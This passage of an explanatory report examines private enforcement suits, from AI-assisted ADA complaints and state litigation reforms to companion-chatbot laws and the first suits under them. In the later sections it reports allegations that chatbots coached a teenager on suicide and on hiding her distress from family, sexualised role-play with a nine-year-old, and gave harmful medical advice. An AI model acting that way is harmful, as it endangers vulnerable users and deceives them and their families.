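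A difference in method probably explains much of the jump from 5% to 29%. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025*, the firm's total includes only cases that courts had coded as "ADA-Other." The Lex Machina search covered suits alleging Title III violations, so it may have included many that courts had coded as something else, such as general civil rights.

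Vu inferred that AI was the cause from lawsuits her firm defends, in which some briefs cited cases that don't exist and others arrived sooner than anyone could have typed them. These are good reasons to think that those plaintiffs used AI, but they don't show how many of the other 1,867 did. Vu's team of five partners had handled at least four such cases since the middle of 2025, according to *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026).

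The wider court data make some role for AI likely. Shah and Levy found that, excluding prisoners' cases, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases for nearly two decades and 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Their filings rose 32% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so most of the increase in ADA suits may be part of a general trend. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 federal complaints, including many by lawyers, through an AI-text detector. It flagged one of 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

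State courts seem to have changed too. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study that found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. This matters for access claims because many are in California's state courts.

None of this proves that AI caused people to sue who otherwise would not have. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other explanations, including rising household debt and the retreat of federal agencies such as the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which by one estimate lost 70% of its lawyers. That retreat could bear directly on ADA suits, since the division enforces the ADA. The response also questions whether AI detectors work on legal documents,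 although the detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is strong evidence that false positives are rare. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, an official of the National Center for State Courts said no one had yet been able to show whether AI brings new cases to court.

People who use AI to write their own complaints don't seem to be mainly serial plaintiffs. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied complaints filed without a lawyer in civil rights cases and a broad group of other statutory cases. It flagged complaints whose style resembled AI writing, based on features such as even sentence lengths and words that language models overuse. In 79.4% of the flagged complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others. Some plaintiffs who were new to the sample may have sued before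 in other kinds of cases.

The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, but among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. This gap doesn't show that AI makes complaints worse, because weak claims may attract more AI use. People with strong claims can more easily find lawyers. Shah and Levy found little change in how such cases end overall. Among those that ended within six months, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterward.

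AI could still make weak claims more profitable, because it cuts the plaintiff's costs without cutting the defendant's. Koya made this argument about serial ADA suits in a 2026 law review article. In the earlier settlement model, a $4,000 claim with a 20% chance of success had a midpoint settlement of $800 when each side paid its own $25,000 in costs. If the plaintiff spends only $500, mostly on the filing fee, and the defendant's costs stay the same, the midpoint rises to $13,050 and a trial becomes worthwhile for the plaintiff. That is almost as much as the $14,650 midpoint for a claim with a 60% chance of success and the same costs.

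These figures are probably too high for most cases, because a defendant can often get a weak suit dismissed long before spending $25,000. Nearly half of the flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study ended before the defendant filed an answer. But a lawyer for employers told Strom that cases against people without lawyers, most of whom she suspects of using AI, can cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. Vu advised companies to fight such suits where they have a good defense, because paying encourages more.

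Judges have started to penalize plaintiffs who misuse AI. Between mid-2023 and March 2026, at least 24 people without lawyers received fines or similar penalties, more than half of them since December 2025, according to a database that Strom cited. The largest penalty was more than $66,000 for the other side's legal fees. These penalties mostly punish fake citations and abusive filings. They do little about a neatly written complaint that relies on a scanner's mistake, and a small business may settle such a claim before any judge reads it.

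## What happened when the rules on private suits changed

Legislatures and courts have often changed the rules on private suits, usually to discourage weak claims. A good reform would lower what a law-abiding business expects to pay in claims and leave a violator's expected payment about the same. The number of suits filed is a poor test of whether a reform has done this, and a drop sometimes means only that plaintiffs are filing in a different court.

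### California's fee for frequent filers

California tried twice to discourage serial disability suits. A 2012 law banned demands for money before filing, required more detailed complaints and reduced minimum damages for businesses that made quick repairs. In October 2015, the legislature added the $1,000 fee for plaintiffs who had filed ten or more complaints in the previous year. Federal judges have assumed that the fee and the stricter pleading rules apply only in state court. A plaintiff could therefore avoid both by suing in federal court under the ADA and adding the state claim for damages.

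The table combines federal counts from Seyfarth Shaw with the state-court complaints that lawyers reported to the California Commission on Disability Access (2018). The later state figures come from the commission's *2023 Annual Report to the Legislature* (2024) and its *Annual Report to the State Legislature 2025*.

| Year | California, federal | California, state (reported) | California, sum | Florida, federal | New York, federal |
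|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 995 | 1,950 | 2,945 | 816 | 125 |
| 2015 | 1,659 | 1,240 | 2,899 | 1,338 | 366 |
| 2017 | 2,751 | 643 | 3,394 | 1,488 | 1,023 |
| 2019 | 4,794 | 322 | 5,116 | 1,885 | 2,635 |
| 2021 | 5,930 | 659 | 6,589 | 1,054 | 2,774 |
| 2022 | 2,519 | 2,170 | 4,689 | 1,350 | 3,173 |
| 2023 | 2,380 | 3,704 | 6,084 | 1,415 | 2,759 |
| 2024 | 3,252 | 3,091 | 6,343 | 1,627 | 2,220 |
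| 2025 | 3,252 | 3,291 | 6,543 | 1,823 | 1,471 |

Between 2015 and 2019, reported state suits in California fell by 74% while federal suits nearly tripled. Federal suits in Florida, which had no such fee, rose by only 41%. In *Arroyo v. Rosas* (2021), the Ninth Circuit described a "wholesale shifting" of these cases into federal court and attributed it to California's reforms.

The fee probably caused some of the shift but not all of it. Federal cases rose from 24% of the complaints reported to the commission in 2013 to 47% in 2015, and the fee applied only at the end of that period. The 2012 law may also have contributed. Comstock's *missing pieces*, a magazine article, reports that federal ADA cases in California rose 34% in the 17 months after that law took effect. But filings were also rising elsewhere. From 2013 to 2014, Seyfarth's count rose 88% in California and 90% in Florida.

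Speed may also have mattered. The California Commission on Disability Access' *2018 Annual Report to the Legislature* (2019) found that federal cases generally settled within 2 to 6 months, while state cases took 12 to 24. A law firm that depends on settlements might have preferred federal court even without the fee.

The fee applied to about one in twenty of the suits it was meant to discourage. The commission received 2,365 complaints in 2017, and plaintiffs with ten or more complaints accounted for 81% of them, or about 1,900. Only 98 complaints came from plaintiffs who identified themselves in state court as high-frequency litigants.

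The fee would have done little to screen out weak claims even if nobody could avoid it. In the earlier settlement example, suppose the plaintiff pays $1,000 to file and recovers it after a win. A claim with a 60% chance of success would then bring in about $17,000 after the fee, down from $17,400. A claim with a 20% chance would bring in $5,000, down from $5,800. The weaker claim loses more, but both are still worth filing.

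The ban on early demands for money is even harder to assess. Lawyers reported 327 letters to the commission in 2013, the ban's first year, and 1,461 in 2017, but only 50 in 2018. The commission speculated that the ban had led lawyers to skip the letter and go straight to court, but that does little to explain a sudden drop in the ban's sixth year. One law firm filed 49% of the complaints in 2018, so a change in that firm's habits could have caused much of the drop.

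### When federal judges refused the damages claims

Federal judges eventually began to stop plaintiffs from using federal court to avoid California's rules. A judge who hears an ADA claim can usually hear a related state claim too, but may decline in exceptional circumstances. In *Arroyo*, the trial judge ruled that a liquor store had violated the ADA, then refused to consider damages under the Unruh Act. The appeals court held that this refusal came too late because the ADA ruling had already decided the state claim.

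In *Vo v. Choi* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a federal court's refusal to hear a state-law damages claim, this time made earlier in the case. Thanh Vo, who uses a wheelchair, had sued the owner of a shopping plaza over its parking. The owner never responded, and Vo won her ADA claim by default, but she would have to file again in state court to seek damages. She said she was not a high-frequency litigant. One of the three appeals judges dissented in part, concluding that the record did not support the finding that Vo was evading California's rules. A refusal of this kind can therefore burden an occasional plaintiff as much as a serial one.

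Federal filings in California fell by 58% between 2021 and 2022. Reported state filings more than tripled over the same period and rose again in 2023. By 2025, combined filings were within 1% of their 2021 total.

This total is approximate. The commission misses many suits, and its figures since 2023 include complaints about websites, which lawyers did not have to report before then. Without website cases, the total fell from about 6,200 in 2021 to 5,400 in 2025, a drop of 13%. The true drop may be smaller, because some of the website submissions were demand letters rather than suits. Either way, most of the suits that disappeared from federal court seem to have moved to state court.

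Besides the judges' refusals, another change in 2022 was the prosecutors' fraud suit against the law firm Potter Handy, filed in April. Piedmont Exedra's *Serial ADA plaintiffs alter tactics and venues as they launch new litigation* reports that ten of the firm's clients had filed 85% of the 2,463 ADA cases in the San Francisco area's federal court in 2021. Filings there fell to 460 in 2022 and 145 in 2023. The drop from 2021 to 2022 accounts for well over half of the statewide decline.

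The prosecutors lost their appeal, but their suit drew attention to whether the firm's clients meant to return to the businesses they sued. Federal judges began holding hearings on the question. At one hearing, a defense lawyer argued that Brian Whitaker, who lived in Los Angeles, had never gone back to any of the 1,733 businesses he had sued. The judge found Whitaker's testimony "not credible." Another judge ordered Whitaker and the firm to pay $35,000 for bad-faith conduct.

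These hearings exposed false statements about plaintiffs' plans but did not establish whether the businesses had broken the law, so a store with an illegal parking space benefited as much as a store with a legal one. Many of the plaintiffs moved to state court, because state law requires that a plaintiff genuinely intended to use the business but does not require an intent to return. Whitaker and two other former Potter Handy clients filed nearly 1,600 state suits between April 2022 and early 2024, according to Piedmont Exedra's figures for each of them.

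Federal court has since regained some of its appeal to plaintiffs. Vu and colleagues counted 2,426 suits in California's federal courts in the first half of 2026, about three-quarters of the 2025 total, even though judges there still refuse to hear the damages claims. One reason may be that losing the $4,000 in damages lowers the settlement model's midpoint only from $17,400 to $15,000 for a claim with a 60% chance of success. A business can defeat a claim without damages by making repairs quickly, but many small businesses may not know that.

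Nobody measured whether these changes made California businesses more accessible. Comstock's magazine noted the lack of measurement soon after the 2012 law, and in 2018 the commission reported that it was still looking for ways to measure compliance. The closest substitute is the share of resolved cases in which lawyers reported that the plaintiff won injunctive relief. It was 75% in 2017, 38% in 2022, 61% in 2023 and 42% in 2025.

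Those figures are weak evidence that state suits produce money and fewer repairs, because the lowest share came in 2022, when most reported outcomes were still from federal cases. Lawyers also reported "another favorable result" in 90% of cases in 2022 and 12% in 2023. Access cases cannot have changed that much in a year, so the lawyers were probably filling out the form differently.

### Stricter standing in New York

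Federal suits in New York peaked at 3,173 in 2022 and fell to 1,471 in 2025, with 485 filed in the first half of 2026. Seyfarth Shaw says plaintiffs moved to state courts in New York and New Jersey because of the stricter standing rulings.

Some of the lawyers apparently moved farther. Illinois had 260 more federal suits in 2025 than in 2024, and Seyfarth thinks some of New York's most prolific plaintiffs' lawyers were behind the increase. The increase was about a third the size of the drop in New York, where federal courts received 749 fewer suits that year. In the first half of 2026, Illinois received 505 suits, more than New York.

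No yearly count of New York's state-court suits exists, so it is unclear how many of the others reappeared there. UsableNet's total for 2025 combines New York with California and covers only digital cases. The decline is therefore good evidence that standing rules affect where lawyers file, but very weak evidence that they reduce the number of claims, since the same lawyer can bring the same complaint against a website's owner in state court.

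### Raising and removing the reward for false patent marking

The clearest evidence that people file more of these suits when they can make more money from them comes from a law about patent labels. Federal law prohibits companies from marking a product with a patent number that does not apply to it in order to deceive the public. Until 2011, anyone could sue and keep half of a fine of up to $500 per offense. Many courts had treated a continuous run of mislabeled products as one offense, so the suits were hardly worth bringing.

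In December 2009, the federal appeals court for patent cases ruled in *Forest Group v. Bon Tool* that every mislabeled article was a separate offense, which made the possible rewards enormous. One suit over more than 21 billion Solo Cup items, mostly lids, carried a theoretical fine of over $10 trillion. Solo Cup won because it had not meant to deceive anyone. Judges could also set a very low fine. The final penalty in *Forest Group* was $180 for each of 38 pairs of construction stilts, or $6,840.

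Filings nevertheless rose from a handful a year to hundreds in 2010. Many plaintiffs searched store shelves for expired patent numbers, which are easy to check against public records. The higher reward is by far the most likely cause of the increase, since the statute's wording had not changed and there is no reason to think companies suddenly began mislabeling more products.

In September 2011, Congress changed the law so that only the government could seek the fine and only people with a competitive injury could sue privately. The changes also applied to pending cases, and suits by uninjured plaintiffs ended almost at once. An appeals court had made the suits harder to bring a few months earlier by requiring plaintiffs to describe the alleged deception in detail, but that requirement alone could not have ended them.

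This reform stopped both sound and unsound claims. Its effect on compliance is nearly impossible to measure, because Congress also made it legal to leave an expired patent number on a product, so some violators became compliant without changing anything. Removing the reward was sensible if outdated labels did little harm, but it would be a poor model for a rule that protects people from serious harm.

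### One recovery per person in Illinois

In August 2024, Illinois lawmakers kept the reward for biometric privacy suits but limited each person to one recovery. The change followed a 2023 ruling by the state's supreme court that a company could violate the law each time it scanned the same worker's fingerprint without proper consent. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that this reading of the law could cost it more than $17 billion in damages to as many as 9,500 workers. The court suggested that the legislature clarify its intent.

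Suppose a company has 100 workers who each scan a finger twice a day, 250 days a year. At $1,000 per negligent violation, a year of scans could have cost the company $50 million before the amendment, but the limit reduces that to $100,000. Collecting signed consent forms from 100 people costs far less, and the amendment made it cheaper by allowing electronic signatures. The company should therefore still have had an incentive to comply, even though the maximum award fell by 99.8%.

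That prediction is based on arithmetic, and apparently no one has tested it by comparing how many employers obtained consent before and after the cap. Filing counts would also be hard to interpret, because the 2023 ruling had increased potential damages only 18 months before the cap, and trial judges disagreed about whether the cap applied to cases already in court. The cap also does not distinguish strong claims from weak ones, although a smaller worst case gives a company with a good defense less reason to settle out of fear.

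### Lower penalties for employers that audit

California's 2024 reform of its Private Attorneys General Act lowers penalties for employers that try to comply. An employer that took "all reasonable steps" to follow workplace law before receiving a notice or a request for records owes at most 15% of the usual penalty. One that takes those steps within 60 days after a notice owes at most 30%. The steps include auditing payroll, correcting what the audit finds, keeping lawful written policies and training supervisors.

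For an employer with 200 workers and 26 pay periods a year, a violation affecting everyone would carry a default penalty of $520,000. The caps reduce that to $78,000 if the employer took the required steps before the notice and to $156,000 if it took them afterward. Acting early therefore saves $78,000, a difference that few of the other reforms create. The law also requires plaintiffs to have personally suffered the violations they allege, with limited exceptions, and gives employers more opportunities to fix problems early.

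The danger is that an employer could buy a superficial audit and a binder of policies just to defend itself in court. A judge would then have to decide whether these were reasonable steps, but since most cases settle, the parties will usually bargain without a ruling on that question.

The reform applied to notices sent on or after June 19, 2024, one day after the governor announced the deal. Lawyers had almost no time to rush to file claims under the old rules, so the date is an unusually clean starting point for comparison. But the number of notices in 2025 and 2026 doesn't show whether employers comply better, because an employer that audits carefully can still receive one. It would be more useful to compare payroll errors before and after the reform, or at least count the employers that qualify for each cap, but no such results seem to be available. Business groups had also agreed to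 withdraw a ballot measure that would have repealed the act, so the reform benefited employees partly by keeping private enforcement in place.

California's access law gives some reason for caution. For years, defendants have rarely used the early conferences and inspections it offers. Even in 2017, they requested a conference in only 2% of reported cases. A reward for good conduct does little if defendants don't know about it or find it easier to pay. Employers with payroll departments and regular lawyers may respond better to such rewards than restaurant owners.

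### Supervising Proposition 65 settlements

California has spent 25 years adding checks to Proposition 65 suits without removing the reward for bringing them. A 2001 law introduced the certificate of merit, and since 2017 the Attorney General has had to tell both sides when he concludes that a claim has no merit.

The certificate requirement is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Under the statute, as published by CalMatters, a judge who finds that there was no exposure to the chemical at all can review the basis for the certificate after the case ends, and can treat the suit as frivolous if the certificate had no credible factual basis. An enforcer who found a harmless trace avoids this review, as does one whose case settled before any finding. The defendant has no automatic right to see the supporting evidence, which makes it harder to tell a strong claim from a weak one. Bills in 2022, 2023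 and 2024 would have required more recent tests or fuller disclosure, but all three failed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

In 2016, the Attorney General also tightened the guidelines for settlements. Under the changes, plaintiffs who claim credit for making a company reduce a chemical should show that at least some of its products had exceeded the level that requires a warning. The changes also limited payments in lieu of penalties.

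Neither reform visibly reduced the number of claims. The number of settlements more than doubled between 2013 and 2018, and notices reached a record in 2024. Lawyers' share of settlement money rose slightly between 2013 and 2018, but that doesn't prove the 2016 guidelines failed, since limiting payments in lieu of penalties raises the lawyers' share even if their fees stay the same. There might have been more weak claims without the certificate, but there is no comparison group to show how many.

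AB 2577, the September 2026 law on settlement approval, also changes how judges handle excessive fees. Previously, a judge who thought the fees were too high could only reject the whole settlement, which delayed any warning or safer product while the parties renegotiated. Under the new law, if the Attorney General objects to the fees and the judge finds only the fees unsupported, the judge must approve everything else, so consumers don't have to wait for the fee decision. The judge then decides the fees separately and can't award more than the parties had agreed.

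The requirement that a settlement benefit the public is looser in the enacted text than in the legislature's summary of the bill. According to the summary, the judge must, in a specified circumstance, find that the defendant will reduce the exposure or give a new warning. Under the enacted text, either of these only creates a presumption of public benefit, so a judge could approve a settlement with neither if the plaintiff proves some other benefit. The text also does not specify how large a reduction must be, so the salsa company that changed only its serving size might still argue that it had reduced exposure.

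Enforcers can also avoid judicial review by settling after they send a notice but before they sue, because the approval requirement covers only settlements of filed suits. They still have to report the terms to the Attorney General. California's experience with the frequent-filer fee suggests that some enforcers will settle before suing if review becomes strict. Anyone evaluating AB 2577 after it takes effect in January should therefore count settlements made before suit as well as those that judges approve.

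### Which reforms have the best evidence

None of these reforms has been shown to reduce weak suits while preserving compliance. Supervising settlements comes closest, because judges have blocked particular bad deals, as in *Epps v. Walmart* and the later tea cases, without changing the underlying rule. But these are successes in individual cases, and they depend on a public official having time to review the filings.

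The second-ranked change is lower penalties for employers that conduct audits. It has the best design because it widens the gap between what careful and careless employers pay, but there are no results yet, and take-up of similar offers in access cases was very low. The Illinois limit ranks third. It probably preserved the incentive to comply, but it does not target weak claims.

Stricter standing rules and the refusal to hear state claims rank lower because they mostly moved suits to other courts, and because they screen for plaintiffs' motives or choice of court rather than whether their claims are true. The frequent-filer fee did the same, even less precisely. Abolishing the reward for false-marking suits reduced filings by far the most, but it ranks last on this test because it ended good suits along with bad ones.

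## AI conduct rules that private parties can enforce

California, Oregon and Washington have passed laws that let private parties sue over companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can keep up something like a personal relationship with a user. None of these laws requires a warning before suit, a certificate of merit or a judge's approval of settlements. Their main check on weak claims is that the plaintiff must have suffered an injury. Only California's law is in force so far.

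### The three chatbot laws compared

| Law | Main duties | Who may sue | What they can win | Time to repair before suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Say the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled; keep a suicide and self-harm protocol; warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors; extra duties to known minors | A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more; injunction; fees | None |
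| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Similar notice and protocol; a yearly public report; for minors, measures against simulated romance, guilt-tripping and false claims about identity | A person who loses money or property or suffers "other injury in fact" | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more; injunction; fees at the judge's discretion | None |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Notice at the start and every three hours, whatever the user believes; measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human; a crisis protocol; for minors, hourly notice and limits on manipulation | A person injured in business or property | Actual damages, with a possible increase capped at $25,000; injunction; fees | None |

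The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) set the same $1,000 minimum. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) instead treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's general Consumer Protection Act and leaves the remedies to that act. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) mistakenly list Washington among the states with statutory damages. A Washington plaintiff has to prove an actual loss, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains. A judge can then increase the award to as much as three times that loss, subject to the cap that Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* gives.

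Washington has the strictest disclosure rule but offers the least reward for enforcing it. Plaintiffs must show an injury to business or property, and distress alone does not count, so someone misled into thinking a free chatbot was human would probably have no claim.

The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. California's definition depends on what a system can do, including whether it can meet a user's "social needs," so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Oregon's definition covers only systems designed to simulate companionship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It should therefore exclude a general-purpose assistant that never raises emotional topics on its own.

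### What counts as a violation, and as an injury

The California and Oregon chatbot laws make companies liable for at least $1,000 per violation, but neither defines "violation." Suppose a chatbot never gives a required notice to a user over 100 conversations, and sends 40 messages in each. The minimum would be $1,000 if a judge counts one violation per user, $100,000 if each conversation counts and $4 million if each message does. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546*, a warning to companies, compares this uncertainty to the early years of the Illinois biometric law. Illinois legislators eventually had to limit each person to one recovery, and the chatbot laws have no such limit.

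JD Supra's description of Oregon's standing requirement as a low bar is less certain. Federal judges use the phrase "injury in fact" for standing, and in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) the Supreme Court of California gave it the federal meaning when it interpreted another consumer law. If judges read SB 243 the same way, a tester who knew that the chatbot was a machine would have trouble establishing standing even in state court. Plaintiffs in disability access suits, by contrast, could escape strict federal standing rules by moving to state court.

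A paying subscriber is in a better position. The plaintiffs in *Kwikset* had bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", and the court held that buyers have lost money if they would not have bought the product without the false label. A subscriber to a companion app could similarly claim that a deception led them to pay. However, many AI companies' terms of service require users to arbitrate disputes individually, which makes class actions harder.

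### California's new law for children

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on children's online safety, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. One of them, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, rewrites the chatbot rules for minors. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its new duties start on July 1, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026).

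SB 243 gives minors extra protection only when the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, knows the user's age. Adam's Law requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must also assess risks before releasing a chatbot, publish a child safety policy, turn off long-term memory by default and submit to independent audits.

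SB 1119's private remedy is narrower than the one in SB 243. Gonzalez (2026), in *California Opens the Courthouse Door*, reports that private plaintiffs can recover actual damages and lawyers' fees. A June version of the bill limited these suits to children who suffered actual harm and parents suing on their behalf (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). Under that version, only public prosecutors could seek fixed amounts, up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

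Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's duties to known minors, which carried the $1,000 minimum. California has expanded what operators owe children while removing the fixed payment for small breaches. Families whose children suffered serious harm still have good reason to sue, but lawyers have much less reason to look for hundreds of chatbots that skip a break reminder. The audits may not help private plaintiffs much either, since the June version kept the reports confidential and allowed the Attorney General to share them only with other public agencies and researchers.

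### Similar rules that only officials enforce

New York has much the same requirements for companion chatbots as these three states, including regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine and referrals to crisis services. But only its attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Both approaches have been in effect since January, so New York would be a useful comparison for California if someone measured how chatbots behave toward users in each state.

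Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, left enforcement to the state attorney general, and so does the statute that replaced it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. National authorities can fine a company that breaks this rule up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

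Private parties also have a role in European enforcement. Anyone can complain to the national authority, and approved consumer organizations can bring collective actions to enforce the AI Act. These organizations cannot collect a bounty for each violation. They are closer to noyb, the privacy group that sent free warnings about cookie banners, than to a law firm that depends on settlements for income.

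### The argument over private suits

Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243 and Adam's Law, presented private suits as a way for families to pursue negligent developers. The authors' statement in the 2026 committee analysis lists the private right of action as one part of a "robust oversight and enforcement framework," alongside audits and public incident reports. It does not explain why private suits are needed in addition to the other measures.

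The history of SB 243 suggests one practical reason. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) discussed whether chatbot companies should have to undergo audits and whether injured people should be able to sue. The final law kept the suits and dropped the audits, leaving private suits as its main check on compliance.

Oregon went furthest by making private suits the only means of enforcing its law. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* contrasts this with the state's privacy and consumer protection statutes, which the attorney general can enforce. The choice seems to have caused little public argument. LexBlog (2026) reports that nobody publicly testified against the bill and it drew only two no votes. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* lists the issues legislators discussed, all of which concern young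 people's use of chatbots and suicide prevention. None concerns who should enforce the law or how plaintiffs might use it.

In California, a business coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce called the duties in SB 1119 overly prescriptive and burdensome, and a startup group said they would cost small companies disproportionately. The trade association for plaintiffs' lawyers wanted a parallel bill to be stronger, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). Lawyers who would bring the suits have an interest in a stronger bill.

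In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would lead companies to bar minors altogether. The bill would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation, and it would have allowed private suits. His fear was reasonable, given how Texas clinics responded to SB 8. A company can't guarantee what its chatbot will say in every conversation, so an absolute prohibition would leave it exposed to suits however careful it was. This is probably why so many duties in the later laws require only "reasonable measures." That wording is fairer to operators, but it makes violations harder to prove and cases harder to settle quickly.

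### The first suits under SB 243

At least two private suits have relied on SB 243, both filed late in its first year. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google in a California state court. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by one of the law firms that represent her, the girl used the Gemini chatbot on a school laptop and by March was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The complaint alleges that the chatbot persuaded her that she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. Besides SB 243, the suit relies on older kinds of claims, including defective design and negligence.

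Google could contest the SB 243 claim on several grounds. Emma encountered Gemini through a search feature, and the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as analyzing source information, though a bot that discusses a teenager's despair for months is hard to fit into that exception. Her residence may be a bigger obstacle to the claim. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes the parents as a North Carolina couple, and the law defines an operator as someone who makes a chatbot platform available to a user in California. Google meets that definition, but a judge may doubt that California's legislature meant to protect users elsewhere. The case has since moved to federal court.

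In the second suit, filed in Los Angeles in December, a California mother is suing Google and the maker of the companion app PolyBuzz for negligence, product liability and violation of California's chatbot law. Barmann (2026), in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured, Via Algorithm*, reports that her nine-year-old daughter allegedly found the app through a YouTube advertisement and that one of its characters allegedly posed as a classmate and described having sex with her.

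Her case shows how narrow SB 243 is, even where the alleged conduct is appalling. When a company knows a user is a minor, the law requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against "directly stating" that the child should engage in sexual conduct. The app's maker could argue that written role-play is neither. It could also deny knowing the girl's age, because she told only the chatbot that she was under 13. A judge may then have to decide whether a company knows what a user tells its software. Adam's Law would have required the company to establish her age or protect her as a child.

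The families in both cases want compensation for serious harm, and $1,000 matters little unless a judge counts each message as a separate violation. Neither suit resembles the quick, inexpensive claims that a fixed minimum tends to encourage.

### Injury suits and state attorneys general

Most people who have sued alleging that a chatbot harmed them have used general law, which doesn't require an AI statute. A Florida mother's suit against Character.AI, a companion app company, over her son's suicide became the leading early case. In 2025 a federal judge let most of the suit proceed and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

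OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has faced the most visible series of these suits. In one, a Florida pastor alleges that the chatbot's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another, a man with bipolar disorder says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

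Some of the lawyers sue repeatedly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that litigates against technology companies, filed four suits against OpenAI with partner firms on October 14, having already filed a dozen. California has combined many of the suits into one coordinated proceeding, so a single judge can decide their common questions. Coordination also tends to produce group settlements, whose terms may change ChatGPT more than any one verdict would.

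On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Florida had done so in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas under its consumer protection laws. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. All ten states object to the same product, so they have no reason to describe it differently each time, although critics of serial ADA plaintiffs treat copied complaints as a sign of abuse.

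The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. A claim about false assurances is easier to bring than one about a chatbot's conduct, because the assurances are public and the state does not have to show how often the chatbot misbehaves. But a company could avoid similar claims in future by promising less, without making the chatbot any safer.

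In November, nonprofit groups brought a much broader claim against companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, alleging that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The three chatbot laws offer little help with such a claim, since they cover disclosures and safeguards in companion chatbots and require an injury that has already happened. Standing is likely to be difficult under other laws too, because a risk shared by all of humanity is hard to present as an injury to one organization.

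### Wiretap claims over chat windows

The AI suits that most resemble serial litigation rely on California's Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law that prohibits secretly listening in on private communications. Anyone whose conversation is intercepted can recover $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is more. Many retailers use an outside company's software to run the chat windows on their websites. Plaintiffs argue that the outside company is eavesdropping on every customer who types a question.

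These cases have the usual features of a bounty-style campaign: plaintiffs can find violations online, damages are fixed, and the same complaint can be used against hundreds of websites. In *Byars v. Hot Topic* (2023), the plaintiff described herself partly as a tester. A federal judge dismissed her claims and criticized the nearly identical complaints that she and her lawyers had filed against other companies.

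Plaintiffs have revived the theory in suits over AI. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google because its AI software had processed their calls. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies. The judge allowed the case to continue because Google allegedly had the ability to use the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it did so. Other judges have required more than that ability. Under the broader reading in *Ambriz*, almost any business that uses another company's AI for customer service could face a claim.

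A business can usually protect itself from wiretap suits over its chatbot by telling customers, before a conversation starts, that a vendor will process it, and by getting their consent. The notice gives customers some useful information but does not change what the chatbot tells them, so even a very successful campaign of wiretap suits would not make its answers more accurate or safer.

### Whether serial suits have arrived

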